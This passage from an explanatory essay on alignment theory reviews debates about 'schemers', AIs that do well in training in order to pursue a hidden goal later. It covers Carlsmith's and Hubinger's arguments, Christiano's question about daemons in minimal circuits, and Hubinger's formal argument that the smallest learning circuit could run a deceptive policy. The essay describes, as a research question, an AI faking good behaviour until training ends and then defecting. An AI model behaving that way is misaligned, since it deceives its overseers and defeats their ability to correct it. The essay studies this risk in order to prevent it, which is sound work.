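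The schemer's advantage depends on the assumption that it differs from other AIs only in its goal, which Carlsmith questions. A schemer reasons about when to cooperate and when to stop, and it may need extra weights to do that well. Fifty extra weights would be enough to cancel what it saves on the pointer to its goal.

A schemer has to find out what its developers want and use that knowledge to choose its actions. An AI with the intended goal needs a pointer to the same knowledge, so the schemer may need one too. Hubinger answers that the schemer doesn't need to store this pointer, because it can work out what to look up each time it acts, using the planning ability that every capable model has. This makes the schemer slower but no more complicated. The reply is convincing if the model has one general planner that works equally well for any goal. If the model instead plans with separate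 methods for different subjects, reasoning about its own training might well require an additional method.

Hubinger expects a schemer's goal to last. A schemer performs equally well whether its goal is coins, stamps or paperclips, so reward no longer favours one goal over another. Only regularisation, such as weight decay, can still change the goal.

Carlsmith also mentions a possibility that would make scheming less likely. A model that keeps concluding that it should do well in training might store that conclusion. Training could then strengthen the stored conclusion, and once the goal that led to it no longer affects behaviour in training, weight decay can slowly erase the goal. But if the model still derives its good behaviour from its goal each time, losing the goal would lower reward. Whether a schemer's motive fades therefore depends on whether training replaces this reasoning with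 a stored conclusion.

### Could the smallest circuit contain a schemer?

The idea that training might cut out a schemer's reasoning predates most of this debate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised it in *Open question* (2018) by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves some problem could contain what he calls a daemon, an optimiser with an aim of its own.

A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops. A computer program can repeat an operation a million times with one short instruction, but a circuit needs a separate set of gates for each repetition. Searching for the smallest circuit therefore penalises computation in a way that searching for the shortest program does not. A very short program could run for an extremely long time, and might even simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve and pursue their own ends. Christiano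 is fairly convinced that daemons would be a problem for a method that considers only program length.

The two penalties can therefore favour different solutions to the same problem. Suppose one solution is a general planner with a simple goal, and the other is a long set of rules for the task with no goal. The last column adds a penalty of 0.01 bits per step.

| Solution | Length | Steps | Cost if only length counts | Cost if time counts too |
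|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a simple goal | 200 bits | 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,200 |
| Rules for the task | 5,000 bits | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,010 |

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would contain no daemons. A daemon that solves the problem in order to get something else must at some point work out whether to solve it. A circuit that left out this reasoning and simply solved the problem would be smaller, would work equally well, and would never decide to stop.

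This is difficult to prove. The obvious approach is to take a circuit with a daemon and show how to remove the unnecessary part, but that part could be entangled with the rest as if it were encrypted. A smaller circuit might exist even though no efficient method could find it.

The intuition also applies to only some daemons. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai pointed out that the smallest circuit that did as well as a human at leaving descendants would probably aim directly at tasty food and good friends, because working out each action from the goal of having descendants would take far more computation. Such a circuit would keep pursuing food and friends even where they no longer led to descendants. Christiano accepted the point and distinguished two kinds of daemons. The first kind aims at something that leads to good performance, while the second aims at something that results from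 good performance, such as survival. Only the second kind are schemers. Penalising computation may discourage schemers while encouraging proxy goals.

In other counterexamples, the problem itself contains the optimiser. A circuit that has to predict an opponent's moves in a game may need to contain a model of the opponent. If the opponent knows about the training, it can play predictably until training ends and then change its strategy. Christiano hoped to exclude such cases, since the circuit contains a hostile agent only because the task was to imitate one.

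### A circuit that learns

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that even the smallest circuit could contain a schemer if the circuit has to learn. Suppose each problem gives the circuit a set of labelled pictures and a new picture to classify. The circuit could store the answers to a few such problems, but with enough of them, a learning method would need fewer gates than a table of answers. The smallest circuit might then search for a good model of the labelled pictures and run whatever model it finds.

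We chose the outer circuit to be as small as possible, but nothing makes the search inside it look for small or fast models. The quickest search may well try simple models first. If the simplest model for some problem is a schemer, such a search will find it, and the smallest circuit will run it.

Hubinger gives a formal version of the argument. He assumes a collection of tasks for which the smallest circuit works by searching for a policy and running it, and assumes that the policy is deceptive on at least one of these tasks. He then combines the tasks into one large task that starts with a randomly chosen member of the collection. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, so it behaves deceptively whenever a task with a deceptive policy is chosen.

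As a commenter noticed, the proof uses no special property of deception, so it would work for any behaviour the circuit might show on one of the tasks. The result therefore depends entirely on whether the assumptions are true.

Another commenter doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognises pictures, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anybody could have designed it. The commenter argued that it could therefore contain excellent ready-made rules instead of learning. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. For a large enough set of curves, he found it hard to imagine anything much better than following the slope downhill, which is already a simple kind of search. The commenter agreed that a table of answers wouldn't work for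 an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good rules to beat a general search.

The outcome may depend on how varied the tasks are. With enough different urns, transformers learned internally, but counting coloured balls is very different from searching for a model that has goals. Ordinary training also doesn't select for the smallest circuit. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, not the number of steps. Christiano thought the puzzle mattered mainly as practice for harder ones, because realistic training favours simplicity so strongly.

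Christiano later called Hubinger's post a reasonably convincing negative answer, and replaced the original question with a narrower one. He asked whether the preference for small circuits never produces schemers itself, but only fails to stop a careless inner search from producing them. If so, it might help to reward the model for applying the same preference in its own searches. An evaluator who understood why this was safer would trust predictions from a careful inner search more than those from a careless one, so training on the evaluator's judgements would push the model towards being careful. Christiano was unsure whether this could work for searches within searches.
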